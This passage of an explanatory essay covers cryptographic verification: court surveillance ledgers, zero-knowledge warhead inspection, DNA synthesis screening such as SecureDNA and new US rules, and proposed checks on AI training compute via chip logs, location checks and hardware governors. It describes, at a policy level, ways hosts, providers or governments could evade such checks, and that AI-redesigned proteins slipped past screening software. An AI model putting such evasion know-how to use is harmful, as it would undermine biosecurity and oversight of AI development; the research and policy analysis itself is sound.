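A prosecutor with a forged order could not prove that it matched one a judge had posted, so the company would see that something was wrong. Once the order's secrecy expired, anyone could ask the court to open its commitment.

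Even a commitment can reveal too much, because in a district with few orders, a single new entry from the local judge might warn a gang that the police are watching it. Frankle and colleagues' system therefore lets the police prove only that their request matches one of up to 1,000 recent orders, and lets judges sign as unnamed members of a larger group of courts.

The courts would also publish statistics on surveillance without revealing individual cases. Each judge would split the relevant number into 12 parts and send one to each of 12 courts of appeals, which would compute the total together. No judge's number could leak as long as at least one of the 12 courts remained honest and secure.

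| Task in the prototype | Time |
|---|---|
| Total for 300 judges, all computing together | nearly 8 minutes |
| Total for 1,000 judges, through 12 appeal courts | under 20 seconds |
| Creating a proof about an order | a few seconds to a couple of minutes |
| Checking that two commitments match | a few thousandths of a second |
| Checking that a commitment matches one of 1,000 | about a third of a second |

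Each proof took up only 287 bytes, though the files needed to create proofs ran to hundreds of megabytes. More complicated statistics, such as how many judges had ordered data from Google more than ten times, could take tens of minutes for a few hundred judges, which is still quick for reports that come out once or twice a year.

These times come from a test that used random numbers instead of real cases and simulated every court on one 16-core computer, so they leave out most of the delays of a real network. The machine and software date from 2018, and better software would make the system faster without changing its design. In 2015, Marleau and colleagues thought that proving knowledge of a message with a given hash could take hours or days, but by 2018 Frankle and colleagues' simplest proofs did much the same thing in seconds.

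Setting up the proof system also requires secret random numbers that the courts have to destroy, because anyone who kept them could later prove false statements. Frankle and colleagues propose that several institutions generate the numbers together, so that one honest institution would be enough to prevent this.

More seriously, the police and a company could conspire to post nothing, or to post a false but consistent story. Frankle and colleagues rely on the trial judge to catch this by checking that the evidence has the right entries in the ledger. That works for ordinary crimes, but much of what intelligence agencies collect never reaches a trial. In *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, Goldwasser and Park proposed similar proofs for the secret court that oversees American intelligence surveillance. The proofs would show that recorded actions were consistent with secret rulings, but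 no trial would expose unrecorded actions.

### Inspecting a warhead without learning its design

New START's inspectors counted warheads on missiles. A treaty that required countries to dismantle warheads, or covered warheads in storage, would need a way to confirm that a sealed container held a real warhead and not a decoy. Inspectors would have to do this without learning how the warhead worked.

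One method is to check a few agreed properties, such as whether the object contains more than a certain mass of plutonium. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed this approach between 1996 and 2002. However, the country being inspected, known as the host, then knows exactly what a decoy needs to pass. A detailed comparison with a genuine warhead is much harder to fool, but the measurements are highly secret. Engineers have tried to hide them behind an information barrier, a machine that takes the measurements and shows only a green or red light. The host worries that the machine will leak its secrets, and the inspectors worry that the host has rigged it to show the wrong light.

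In 2012, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to inspect nuclear warheads without ever recording the secret information. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* explains the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to prove that they contain the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same secret number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob opens nine pairs to check that the numbers match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair. If Bob counts the same total in both buckets, the bags held the same number, but he can't tell what that number was because he doesn't know how many marbles were already in each bucket.

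In their later design, which they published in *Nature* as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), the marbles are neutrons and the buckets are tubes of gel full of tiny superheated droplets. When a neutron hits a droplet, the droplet swells into a visible bubble. The tubes contain no electronics that either side could tamper with. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, set out the procedure:

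1. The inspector picks a warhead at random from a deployed missile to serve as the reference. It and the item under test go into sealed containers.
2. The two sides agree on a total bubble count for every detector, say 1,000, which is what a detector would record with nothing in front of it.
3. The inspector announces the angles and detector positions she wants to use.
4. The host calculates how many bubbles a genuine warhead would produce at each position and secretly adds the rest in advance. Where a genuine warhead would produce 300, the host preloads 700.
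5. The host offers two sets of preloaded detectors, and the inspector decides which to use on the reference and which on the test item.
6. The neutron source irradiates both objects, and the inspector counts the bubbles.

If both objects are genuine and the host has been honest, every detector shows about 1,000 bubbles. The inspector knew that number beforehand, so she learns nothing about the design.

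The random variation in the counts must not reveal anything either. The standard deviation of such a count is the square root of its average, so a total that averages 1,000 normally varies by about 32. If the host preloaded exactly 700 bubbles every time, only the other 300 would vary, and the standard deviation would be about 17. An inspector who saw enough readings could then work out the 300. The host therefore has to let the preload vary randomly too.

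Suppose the test item is a decoy that lets more neutrons through and produces 400 bubbles instead of 300. With a preload of 700, the detector shows 1,100, about three standard deviations above the expected 1,000. The host could prepare a detector with a preload of only 600 for the decoy, but the inspector chooses which item it measures. If she puts it on the reference, that detector shows 900 and the one on the decoy shows 1,100. The host has one chance in two of escaping detection in each round and one in 32 of escaping it in all five. Glaser (2015) gave close to the same figures in a talk, putting the inspector's confidence at 50 per cent after one round and 95 per cent after five.

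Failed tests also reveal something about the objects, so the host can protect its secrets only by following the rules.

Glaser and colleagues first tested the design in computer simulations. In place of a warhead they used a British calibration object with no nuclear material, and their decoy was the same object with its tungsten replaced by lead. They set the test to wrongly flag 5 per cent of genuine items, which inspectors would then measure again. With the best of several statistical tests, 60 to 65 detectors were enough to keep the share of missed decoys below 1 per cent. The simulation left out neutrons that bounce off the room's walls, and replacing tungsten with lead is a fairly crude substitution.

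### Experiments with the neutron test

Researchers at Princeton built a small version with seven bubble detectors and reported the results in 2016. They arranged two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel in place of warhead parts. They measured each arrangement ten times and added up the bubbles. The agreed total was 1,191 per detector. A P-value is the chance that a genuine item would produce readings at least as far from flat as those observed.

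| Item under test | P-value |
|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | 0.47 |
| Pattern reversed from left to right | less than 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube added | less than 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube removed | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 0.013 |

The method easily caught the first three decoys. The last would fail a test that rejects 5 per cent of genuine items but pass one that rejects 1 per cent, so the host and the inspector would have to either repeat the measurement or agree on how many false alarms to accept. The experiment showed that preloading works, but it used only one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material, so it did not show that the method could catch a well-designed decoy of a real weapon.

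A real inspection would also require great precision. Marleau and colleagues examined the proposal at Sandia and discussed it with other weapons specialists at an exercise in September 2014. They warned that a slight misalignment would make the edges of the warhead's components show up in the readings. Errors too small to notice in one inspection could add up over many. If the neutron source failed to fire, the detectors would show the entire preload, from which the inspector could reconstruct the secret image. Computers can quickly repeat tests to rule out mistakes, but each warhead measurement could take from tens of minutes to hours.

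Another method, developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), shines high-energy photons through the warhead onto a metal foil. Nuclei of each isotope absorb photons of particular energies, so the more of an isotope the warhead contains, the fewer of those photons reach the foil and make it glow. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026) contrasts this with methods that form an image of the warhead from an array of detectors. An inspector who doesn't know the foil's composition can compare the glow from two objects but can't work out what either contains, so the composition can act as a sort of physical key.

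The most recent design returns to the information barrier in a much simpler form. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, identify isotopes by the neutrons they absorb. They use a small number of large analogue parts instead of digital electronics, with the aim of making the equipment much easier for both sides to check. This is less ambitious than a design that never records the secret, but perhaps easier to develop for use in a treaty.

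### Finding a genuine warhead to compare with

All these comparisons show only that two objects are alike. As Marleau and colleagues point out, if the host presented only identical empty containers, every item would pass. The inspector therefore needs at least one object she already knows is a warhead, and Glaser and colleagues' method requires it at every inspection. Somebody would have to guard it for years in a way that satisfied both countries.

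The best idea so far is to choose the reference warhead from a deployed missile, without warning. A country that put decoys on its missiles would weaken its own deterrent, so most deployed warheads are probably real. Even if one in 20 were a decoy, a random choice would be genuine 95 per cent of the time. The inspector could also take several warheads from different missiles and compare them all with the stored ones. If they all match and at least one is real, they are all real.

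The host might still swap the warhead between the missile and the test site. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017), which describes a test of the MIT method, treats the reference as an open question because a complete answer would require classified knowledge of how a country handles its stockpile. Even a perfect reference would help only with the warheads a country declared. A country could dismantle 100 genuine warheads in front of inspectors and keep another 100 in an undeclared tunnel.

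### False records, captured keys and secret targets

These methods can all prove that records agree with one another, but not that the records are accurate. A dishonest researcher could hold a photograph of a closed freezer in front of a laboratory's monitoring camera, and every later proof about the footage would still be correct. Monitors can make this harder with non-cryptographic measures, such as tamper-resistant cameras, surprise visits, or giving people inside the laboratory a reason to report fraud.

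Keys are another weak point. Suppose each of the three holders has a 1 per cent chance of having its share of the key stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that thieves get the two shares they need that year is about 0.03 per cent. Replacing the shares regularly makes stealing them one at a time harder, but it doesn't help against a government that controls two of the holders.

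Someone who copies the encrypted recordings today might also be able to read them in 30 years if computers or mathematics improve enough. Some methods stay secure however powerful the thief's computer is. A single share of a split key reveals nothing about the key, and some commitments hide their contents just as completely. Frankle and colleagues recommend this stronger kind of secrecy for national security, though the methods that provide it are usually somewhat slower.

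Computing power affects which questions a monitor can answer. Adding up numbers from 1,000 judges takes little of it, while analysing encrypted video from 1,000 freezers takes far more. Designers who lack the computing power to keep the data encrypted throughout may be tempted to decrypt it for part of the process, and the privacy of the whole system then depends on whoever runs that part.

Secrecy can also hide abuses of the list. The chemical supplier sees only scrambled entries, so it can't tell whether the owner has added a harmless medicine that the government wants to track. Critics raised a similar objection to Apple's plan to scan images for child abuse material. The owner could publish a cryptographic commitment to the list, let several independent bodies examine it in private, and prove that each check used the version those bodies approved. This would stop the owner from adding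 entries unnoticed, but the public would still have to trust the examiners to approve the right targets.

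## Screening DNA synthesis orders

A scientist who needs a piece of DNA can type its sequence, a string of the letters A, C, G and T, into a company's website, and the company will make the molecule and mail it to her. According to *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025), by the American research consortium EBRC, short pieces can arrive within 24 hours in many parts of the world, and gene-length pieces take about a week. Someone who wanted to build a dangerous virus could use the same service, so many companies check each order before making the DNA.

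These checks are the closest working example of provably beneficial surveillance. They screen for one kind of dangerous act, at a step that most people trying to engineer a virus would have to go through. One screening system, SecureDNA, also uses cryptography to hide the orders from its operators.

### How a provider checks an order

A DNA synthesis provider usually runs software that compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a match, the provider's staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. The customer matters because a vaccine laboratory may have good reason to want a gene that should not be sent to an unknown buyer.

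In 2009, five large providers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and agreed on a common protocol. ATUM's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* sets out the protocol's original terms. Members screen the complete sequence of every gene order, and the proteins it could encode, against a database of regulated pathogens and public sequence databanks. They also identify each customer and keep records of customers, orders and screening results. Under an updated version described in SynBioBeta's *Bioeconomy Policy*, members supply genes from regulated pathogens only to verified laboratories doing legitimate research, and never to resellers.

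The consortium had 23 members by 2022, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). To join, a company has to show that it can screen orders, but it doesn't have to pass another test afterwards. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who heads a company that screens its own orders, calls the arrangement useful but "largely an honor system".

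The consortium's share of the market is uncertain. When it began, the trade magazine GEN reported that its five founders made 80 per cent of all synthesised genes. Fifteen years later, *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) gave the same figure as an estimate of the share of the world's DNA synthesis that members monitor. Both figures measure volume, and the share of companies is much smaller. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) counts roughly 200 providers of gene-length DNA, so 23 members would be about one in nine.

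Even providers that screen may treat the same order differently. In 2025 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement agency, ordered DNA containing fragments of viral genomes for its work on reference materials. *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* reports that providers followed up with NIST before proceeding on nine of twelve such orders, but not on the other three. Those three providers may not have screened, may have judged the sequences safe, or may have recognised NIST as a legitimate customer. The exercise therefore shows little about how they would have treated a customer they didn't know.

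### SecureDNA step by step

Like the chemical supplier's check against a secret list, SecureDNA tries to hide both the list of hazards and the customer's order, which may contain trade secrets. A Swiss foundation offers the system free of charge. The system's designers include Adi Shamir, whose method it uses to split its key. An order goes through five steps:

1. The provider's software cuts the order into every overlapping piece of a fixed length. For example, an order of 1,000 letters contains 971 overlapping pieces of 30 letters. The software also translates the DNA into pieces of the proteins it could encode.
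2. The software disguises each piece with a random number, using an oblivious function, and sends the disguised pieces to several key holders. No readable DNA leaves the provider.
3. Each key holder applies its share of a secret key and returns the result. In the published example, any three of five holders are enough. They learn neither the original piece nor the final result.
4. The provider's software combines the replies and removes the disguise, which leaves a code for each piece. It sends these codes to the database operator.
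5. The operator compares them with codes made from the hazard list using the same key. It answers "accepted", "alert" or "denied", and adds a signed and dated statement of how many pieces it checked against which version of the list.

The database operator learns the length of the order and which coded entries it matched, and may be able to tell when two customers' orders share pieces. It can't turn the codes back into DNA sequences without the key holders' help. The signed statement gives the provider evidence that it took care, which could help protect it from liability if somebody later misused the DNA.

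The provider still sees the whole order, because it has to make the DNA. But with a benchtop synthesiser, a machine that prints DNA in the customer's laboratory, nobody outside the laboratory has to see the order. SecureDNA's decision is final for these machines, while a commercial provider's staff can overrule it.

The hazard list stays hidden because the operator holds only the codes, and the key holders limit how many pieces anyone can check. Baum and colleagues say they designed the system so that nobody needs to know the whole list. A scientist who discovered a new threat could add it without revealing it to the operator, the key holders or the other contributing scientists. When Baum and colleagues published the design, however, every entry was a publicly known hazard.

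Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, describe a curator who fills the list of hazards and knows its contents. The SecureDNA team told them that secrecy was not very important for most entries, since public documents already describe most known hazards, but that it mattered for the few newly discovered ones. They also found a weakness in how the system's computers confirmed one another's identity, and version 1.1.0 of the software fixed it.

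Because the key is split, an outsider who broke into one server would learn little, but customers still depend on the honesty of the SecureDNA Foundation, which set up all the servers. In Sherman and colleagues' account, the foundation generates the key, issues the certificates that identify everyone in the system, and releases the software. In the 2024 prototype, it also ran the key servers and the database.

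### Speed, false alarms and missed hazards

Baum and colleagues tested SecureDNA on more than 150,000 genes and shorter pieces of DNA, about 67 million DNA letters in all, that providers in the United States, Europe and China had made for real customers. Over 99 per cent passed. They estimate that the system would initially refuse fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide.

They report no random false alarms, but they counted a refusal as correct if the gene came from a close relative of a listed hazard. Nearly two in five of the refused genes came from such relatives. Almost all of these relatives can cause disease in people or animals, so the caution is reasonable, though a researcher studying one of the milder ones might still call the refusal a false alarm.

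The check usually took less time than a provider's website takes to load. The prototype could screen 10 billion letters a year and cost about $8,000 a year to run. The developers estimate that $50,000 of hardware could screen all the world's orders for five years. SecureDNA is much faster than software that analyses encrypted video because it only has to check whether two codes are identical. These figures are the developers' own, and they describe what the system could handle, not how many providers have used it since it became available in late 2022.

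A low rate of false alarms also doesn't show how many dangerous orders get through. Since August 2025, NIST has offered providers a monthly test of 1,000 sequences, including 200 known hazards and 200 known to be harmless. By July 2026, the median provider flagged 96.75 per cent of the hazards, missing six or seven of the 200, against a pass mark of 95 per cent. The results come only from providers that returned their answers, and the test covers recognition of known hazards but not customer checks.

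Dangerous sequences that nobody has listed are harder to recognise. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann and his co-authors reported in *Science* that screening software missed some harmful proteins that AI tools had redesigned, and that patched versions caught many more of them. NIST has since tested redesigned versions of harmless proteins and found that they don't necessarily work. A sequence that the software misses may therefore be harmless, though nobody can count on this as design tools improve.

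### Why some providers don't screen

Gammack notes that screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning customers away, so a provider that skips it may win the order. Staff of Sentinel Bio, which funds work on DNA screening, wrote a field guide published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. They estimate that software can check the sequence itself very cheaply. Most of the cost comes from checking customers, which cost $14.04 per customer in one study when a person did it. By comparison, a typical gene-length order costs between $70 and $210.

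Suppose a new customer wants DNA that any provider could sell for $100. A provider that checks the customer and passes on the full cost has to charge about $114, while one that doesn't check can charge $100. In the same study, AI-assisted checks were at least as accurate and cost only $1.18 per customer, which would cut the difference to about 1 per cent. The cost matters less for a regular customer, because the provider doesn't need to investigate them from scratch each time.

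However, providers face the same problem as the five firms, because even a cheap check brings them almost no benefit. If it prevents an outbreak, most of the benefit goes to people who never bought any DNA. Without good records, investigators would also find it hard to trace misused DNA to its maker, so a careless provider has little reason to fear a lawsuit. No one is known to have built a biological weapon from synthetic DNA, and many providers consider the risk small.

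A provider that doesn't screen also makes other providers' checks less effective, because a customer whom one company refuses can try another. In IFP's model, raising the share of providers that screen from 10 to 20 per cent adds almost no protection, but protection improves rapidly once the share passes 50 or 60 per cent. The guide recommends a target of more than 80 per cent by 2030. At that level, someone seeking dangerous DNA runs a serious risk that a provider will report them to the police.

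The guide compares this with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, even though fewer than 2 per cent of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which ones did. The comparison is weaker for people in the apocalyptic residual, who may not care about getting caught as long as they succeed. The model's exact percentages are also uncertain, because there are no known attacks from which to estimate its probabilities.

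An assurance contract, in which each provider promises to screen once enough others have promised too, does not suit a threshold like this well, because the consortium's members already screen without one and the other providers can keep undercutting them. The members have therefore asked governments to make screening compulsory for everyone. In June 2026 several American DNA makers signed an open letter calling for such a law, as FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also signed the letter.

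Providers that support a law may also gain from it if smaller rivals find it harder to comply. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry bends rules to its own advantage, among the risks of American policy.

### The rules in late 2026

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how American policy developed through a series of reactions. The government issued voluntary guidance in 2010. In April 2024 it issued a framework that required scientists with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from providers that screen orders, but the government accepted the providers' word that they did. An executive order in May 2025 directed agencies to revise or replace that framework.

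The White House issued the replacement, NSTM-6, on 5 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, explains its terms. Scientists with federal life sciences funding may buy DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers only from certified suppliers. A supplier has to verify its customers, screen every order of 50 letters or more with software that NIST has tested, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A benchtop machine may run only jobs that an approved screener has authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.

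The policy takes full effect in October 2027. A scientist who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against their whole institution. This gives universities a strong reason to monitor what their researchers buy.

NSTM-6 doesn't cover laboratories, companies or individuals who use private money, and a supplier that serves only such customers has little reason to pay for screening. A future administration could also change the policy, and NIST's part depends on available funding. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would help close the gap. The Senate bill, from Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would require every provider selling to American customers to screen, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, and would check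 compliance through audits and adversarial tests. Neither bill had become law by mid-November.

The British government published screening guidance in October 2024 and commissioned RAND Europe to study how many providers and users had adopted it. The guidance is voluntary, but according to IFP, the government has since named mandatory screening as a priority. IFP also cites an estimate that each £1 spent on mandatory screening in Britain would bring £3.50 in benefits from avoided pandemics. Such an estimate depends heavily on the probability of a pandemic from synthetic DNA, which is hard to estimate.

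The European Union's planned Biotech Act would mostly loosen regulation, but it includes screening as a security measure. As of June 2026, neither Britain nor the EU had a screening mandate in force.

American rules can still influence providers abroad. IFP describes a German provider that began using better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. Hopkins thinks access to the American market may spread screening more effectively than diplomacy. This incentive resembles Nordhaus's climate club, in which countries that don't join lose trade. The incentive is probably weaker in China, which has about a third of the world's gene-length providers, because many of their customers don't rely on American grants.

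### Encrypted records for use after an outbreak

Screening can only stop orders that somebody recognises as dangerous. In 2024, the protein designer David Baker and the geneticist George Church proposed in *Science* that DNA makers should also keep encrypted records of what they make, which investigators could open in an emergency. If a new pathogen caused an outbreak, investigators could search the records for its DNA and find out who had ordered it.

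Baum and colleagues suggest how SecureDNA could support such records. Providers would store the codes from past orders, and several trusted parties would hold shares of the old keys. After a catastrophe, those parties could release the keys so that investigators could test the stored codes against the new pathogen. If the system changed keys every two weeks, the parties might need to release only the keys for the months before the outbreak, and older orders would stay private.

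The records would be useful even if nobody opened them. A customer who knew that investigators could later trace an order would have a reason not to place it, and a careless provider would have more reason to fear liability. However, the records would cover only providers that kept them, and tracing an order wouldn't undo an outbreak.

Encrypted records also need a strict rule about what counts as an emergency, because a drug company might want to know what its rivals had ordered, and a government might want to identify everyone working on a controversial subject. The records that NSTM-6 requires suppliers to keep for eight years are useful for tracing orders too, but customers have to trust each supplier not to misuse what it can read.

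### Hazards created by defensive work

Research on defending against viruses, like the tools for designing them, has dangerous uses as well as good ones. It can create hazards through the information it collects and the people it trains.

Some research programmes look for viruses that could cause new pandemics and publish their genomes, and one keeps a public list that ranks viruses by threat. This is meant to help people prepare, but a would-be attacker could also use the list to learn what to look for. Collecting facts can be risky even if each is already public. When Nielsen published the text of his 2026 talk, he left out a section on specific viruses because he saw no good reason to gather the details in one place.

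Screening needs a list of hazards. With a public list, providers know what to refuse and customers can challenge mistakes, but anyone can learn from each new entry that experts consider something dangerous. Keeping entries secret avoids this but makes mistakes harder to challenge. SecureDNA can show a provider which public hazard an order matched, but it couldn't do that for a secret hazard without revealing it.

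Studies of how well screening works raise a similar problem. Several remain unpublished, partly to avoid revealing weaknesses, according to IFP's guide, whose authors worked on one of them. Withholding them is sensible, but it means that outsiders cannot check some of the evidence that voluntary screening is inadequate.

The American anthrax attacks of 2001 show how defensive work might train an attacker. Letters containing anthrax spores killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the case. In 2011 a National Research Council panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker got his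 skills and materials from a programme meant to protect people from anthrax. The attacks also led the government to spend much more on biodefence, which gave more people similar training and access.

Screening DNA orders wouldn't have prevented those attacks, because the sender already had the spores. Screening also has to let authorised scientists order dangerous DNA for legitimate research. In SecureDNA, a laboratory's biosafety officer can sign an electronic token that lists what its members may order. Whenever someone uses the token to buy a listed hazard, the system notifies the head of the laboratory, the biosafety officer and the institution's legal department. They can then question an unusual order, but they can't tell from it what a researcher does with material already in the freezer.

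## Verifying limits on AI development

Training a leading AI model requires thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months, just as making a virus from scratch requires DNA from a company or a machine. If companies or countries agreed to limit AI development, inspectors could start with the chips, because compute, the computing power used to train or run AI systems, leaves far more physical evidence than software does.

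### Why inspectors would start with compute

The largest operating AI data centre has a capacity of about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. That is close to the output of a large nuclear reactor, and a site that size is hard to hide from satellites. The chips also come from very few factories. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, argued that governments could record each advanced chip when it is made and track who owns it afterwards.

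Knowing where AI chips are doesn't show what they are used for. A company needs the same hardware to train a model that helps doctors as to train one that helps hackers, and only the code and data differ. Shavit compares this to uranium enrichment. The same centrifuges can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs, so countries let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check how they use them.

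AI inspectors would have to check that the work a company declares follows the rules, and that the company isn't doing undeclared work in known or unknown data centres.

### Matching chip logs to training records

Shavit's proposal covers the declared work and known data centres. While a model is training, each chip holds part of its weights, and the scheme uses those numbers as a sort of fingerprint:

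1. At random moments, the chip's built-in software (its firmware) copies the weights in its memory and calculates a hash of them. The company keeps the copy. The chip either stores the hash or sends it to a server that the inspectors trust.
2. The company keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random. They check each one's serial number, read its hashes and look for signs of tampering.
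4. For each hash, the company supplies a hashed version of the matching transcript. The two sides then check together that training in the way the transcript describes would have produced those weights.
5. The inspectors check the transcript against the rules, which might limit the amount of compute or ban certain training data.

The scheme relies on the assumption that two different training runs are unlikely to produce the same millions of weights. If a company can't invent a false history that leads to the recorded weights, it has to reveal the true one. The inspectors, who might work for the company's own government or a foreign one, would learn whether the run broke a rule, while the model, data and settings would stay secret.

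Inspectors would need to check only a small share of the chips. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and uses 314 of them for a year on a forbidden run. Each chip records its weights every ten days on average, so in any month a chip used for the run has a 95 per cent chance of recording some evidence. If inspectors look at each chosen chip's logs for the past month, the number of chips they have to check in a year is

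*n* = log(1 − *p*) ÷ log(1 − 0.95*k* ÷ *C*)

where *p* is the chance of catching the run, *k* is the number of chips in it and *C* is the number the company owns. For a 90 per cent chance, *n* is 771, or about 64 chips a month.

Shavit also estimated what it would take to cover the whole world. He assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of the time, and a limit of 10²⁵ calculations per training run. Inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector could check 1,000, the job would take 232 people, and the IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021. With a limit of 10²⁷ calculations, the same formula gives only about 2,300 checks a year, which is work for three people. (The formula covers only runs at least twice as large as the limit, because weights recorded before a run passes the limit prove nothing.)

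Much of the scheme was unsolved when Shavit proposed it. Repeating a whole training run to check a transcript would take as much computing as the original, and training rarely gives exactly the same result twice. Inspectors therefore need a test that covers only a small part of a run but that a dishonest company can't fool. Firmware also can't reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so owners would need a way to exempt some of their chips. Hundreds of thousands of chips were already in use by 2023, many without the security features the scheme needs.

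### Several kinds of evidence at once

Inspectors can use several verification methods in case one fails. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle check a whole agreement by itself.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log their own activity | The parties may not trust the chip's makers |
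| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Meters measure power use or other physical signs of activity | Checking the declared work needs a separate, trusted set of computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can safely report violations | Those who know may be few and loyal |
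| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Each country spies on the others | Third parties can't easily check the findings |

The sensors would work rather like an audit of a company's accounts. Suppose a data centre's power use suggests that it did 1,000 units of computing in a month. The company declares jobs totalling 800 units, and inspectors confirm some of them by repeating parts of the work on a small cluster that both sides guard. The company then has to explain the other 200 units. Its code and models never leave the guarded cluster, so a rival learns only whether the declared jobs account for the computing done.

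Several layers of verification help most when they fail for different reasons. If three layers each had a 60 per cent chance of catching a violation and failed independently, at least one would catch it about 94 per cent of the time. Baker and colleagues call their layers largely independent. I expect the layers would be less independent against a government determined to cheat, because it could intimidate whistleblowers and interfere with the sensors at the same time.

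The three layers that rely on people could start with little preparation. Baker and colleagues think the technical layers can probably be evaded until researchers solve a long list of problems, such as making tamper-proof enclosures and building clusters that rival countries would both trust. Their paper, which draws on 18 interviews with experts, had not been through formal peer review. It covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and it leaves open whether a rule that inspectors can check, such as a cap on training compute, would prevent the harm that worries people.

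In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) start with possible agreements rather than devices. They consider five families of agreements and how countries might verify each, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where several of them work. IAPS, a think tank that contributed to the work, explains in a summary of the same title that they deliberately made pessimistic assumptions about both technology and politics. This is a sensible way to test a treaty, because countries most need verification when they distrust each other.

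The Oxford group also points out that a method acceptable for road traffic data may be useless for state secrets or the formula for Coca-Cola. Harack's *AI Verification* (2026) argues that new tools could let states and companies prove they are following rules without exposing such secrets. These tools would ease the trade-off between transparency and security that has blocked many arms agreements, but only if both sides trusted them.

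### Checking where chips are

The simplest proposal for chips is to check their location. A trusted server sends a chip a challenge that only that chip can answer, using its secret key, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 3,000 kilometres in a hundredth of a second. If the reply arrives within that time, the chip can't be more than about 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. An owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer.

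This location check would let a chip's maker or an export authority confirm that the chip was still roughly where its owner said, without revealing what it was computing. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports that a rudimentary version has worked on H100 chips. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own version, which would measure the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Lawmakers were considering using the technology to catch smugglers.

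*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates this kind of check as highly feasible within two to four years but fairly imprecise. A result accurate to 1,500 kilometres might show that a chip had left the country, but not which building it was in. The check also depends on the key staying inside the chip. If someone extracted the key, a computer in the right place could respond in place of a chip on another continent.

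### Chips that enforce a limit themselves

Some researchers want the hardware to enforce the rules as well as report on compliance. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design called FlexHEG, in which tamper-resistant hardware could check compliance with many different rules without revealing the work being done. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a version in which a second processor sits beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure, monitors every instruction and all the data going in and out, and counts the calculations.

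Suppose two countries agree that nobody may use more than 10²⁷ calculations to train a model without both countries' approval. The second processor could confirm to both that a run had stayed within the limit without revealing anything else about it. If the processor could also stop the chip, inspectors would have less need to catch violations afterwards, and the chip's location would hardly matter.

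Anyone who secretly controlled the second processor could report false totals, and perhaps see all the data passing through. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls the processor a single point of failure. It also describes counting calculations in hardware as the most technically ambitious of the monitoring proposals.

Much of the software doesn't exist yet either. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that advanced AI systems could write it, while other AI systems with at least as much computing power look for mistakes. That might save years of work, but rival governments that made an agreement because they were worried about AI would then have to trust software that AI systems had written and checked.

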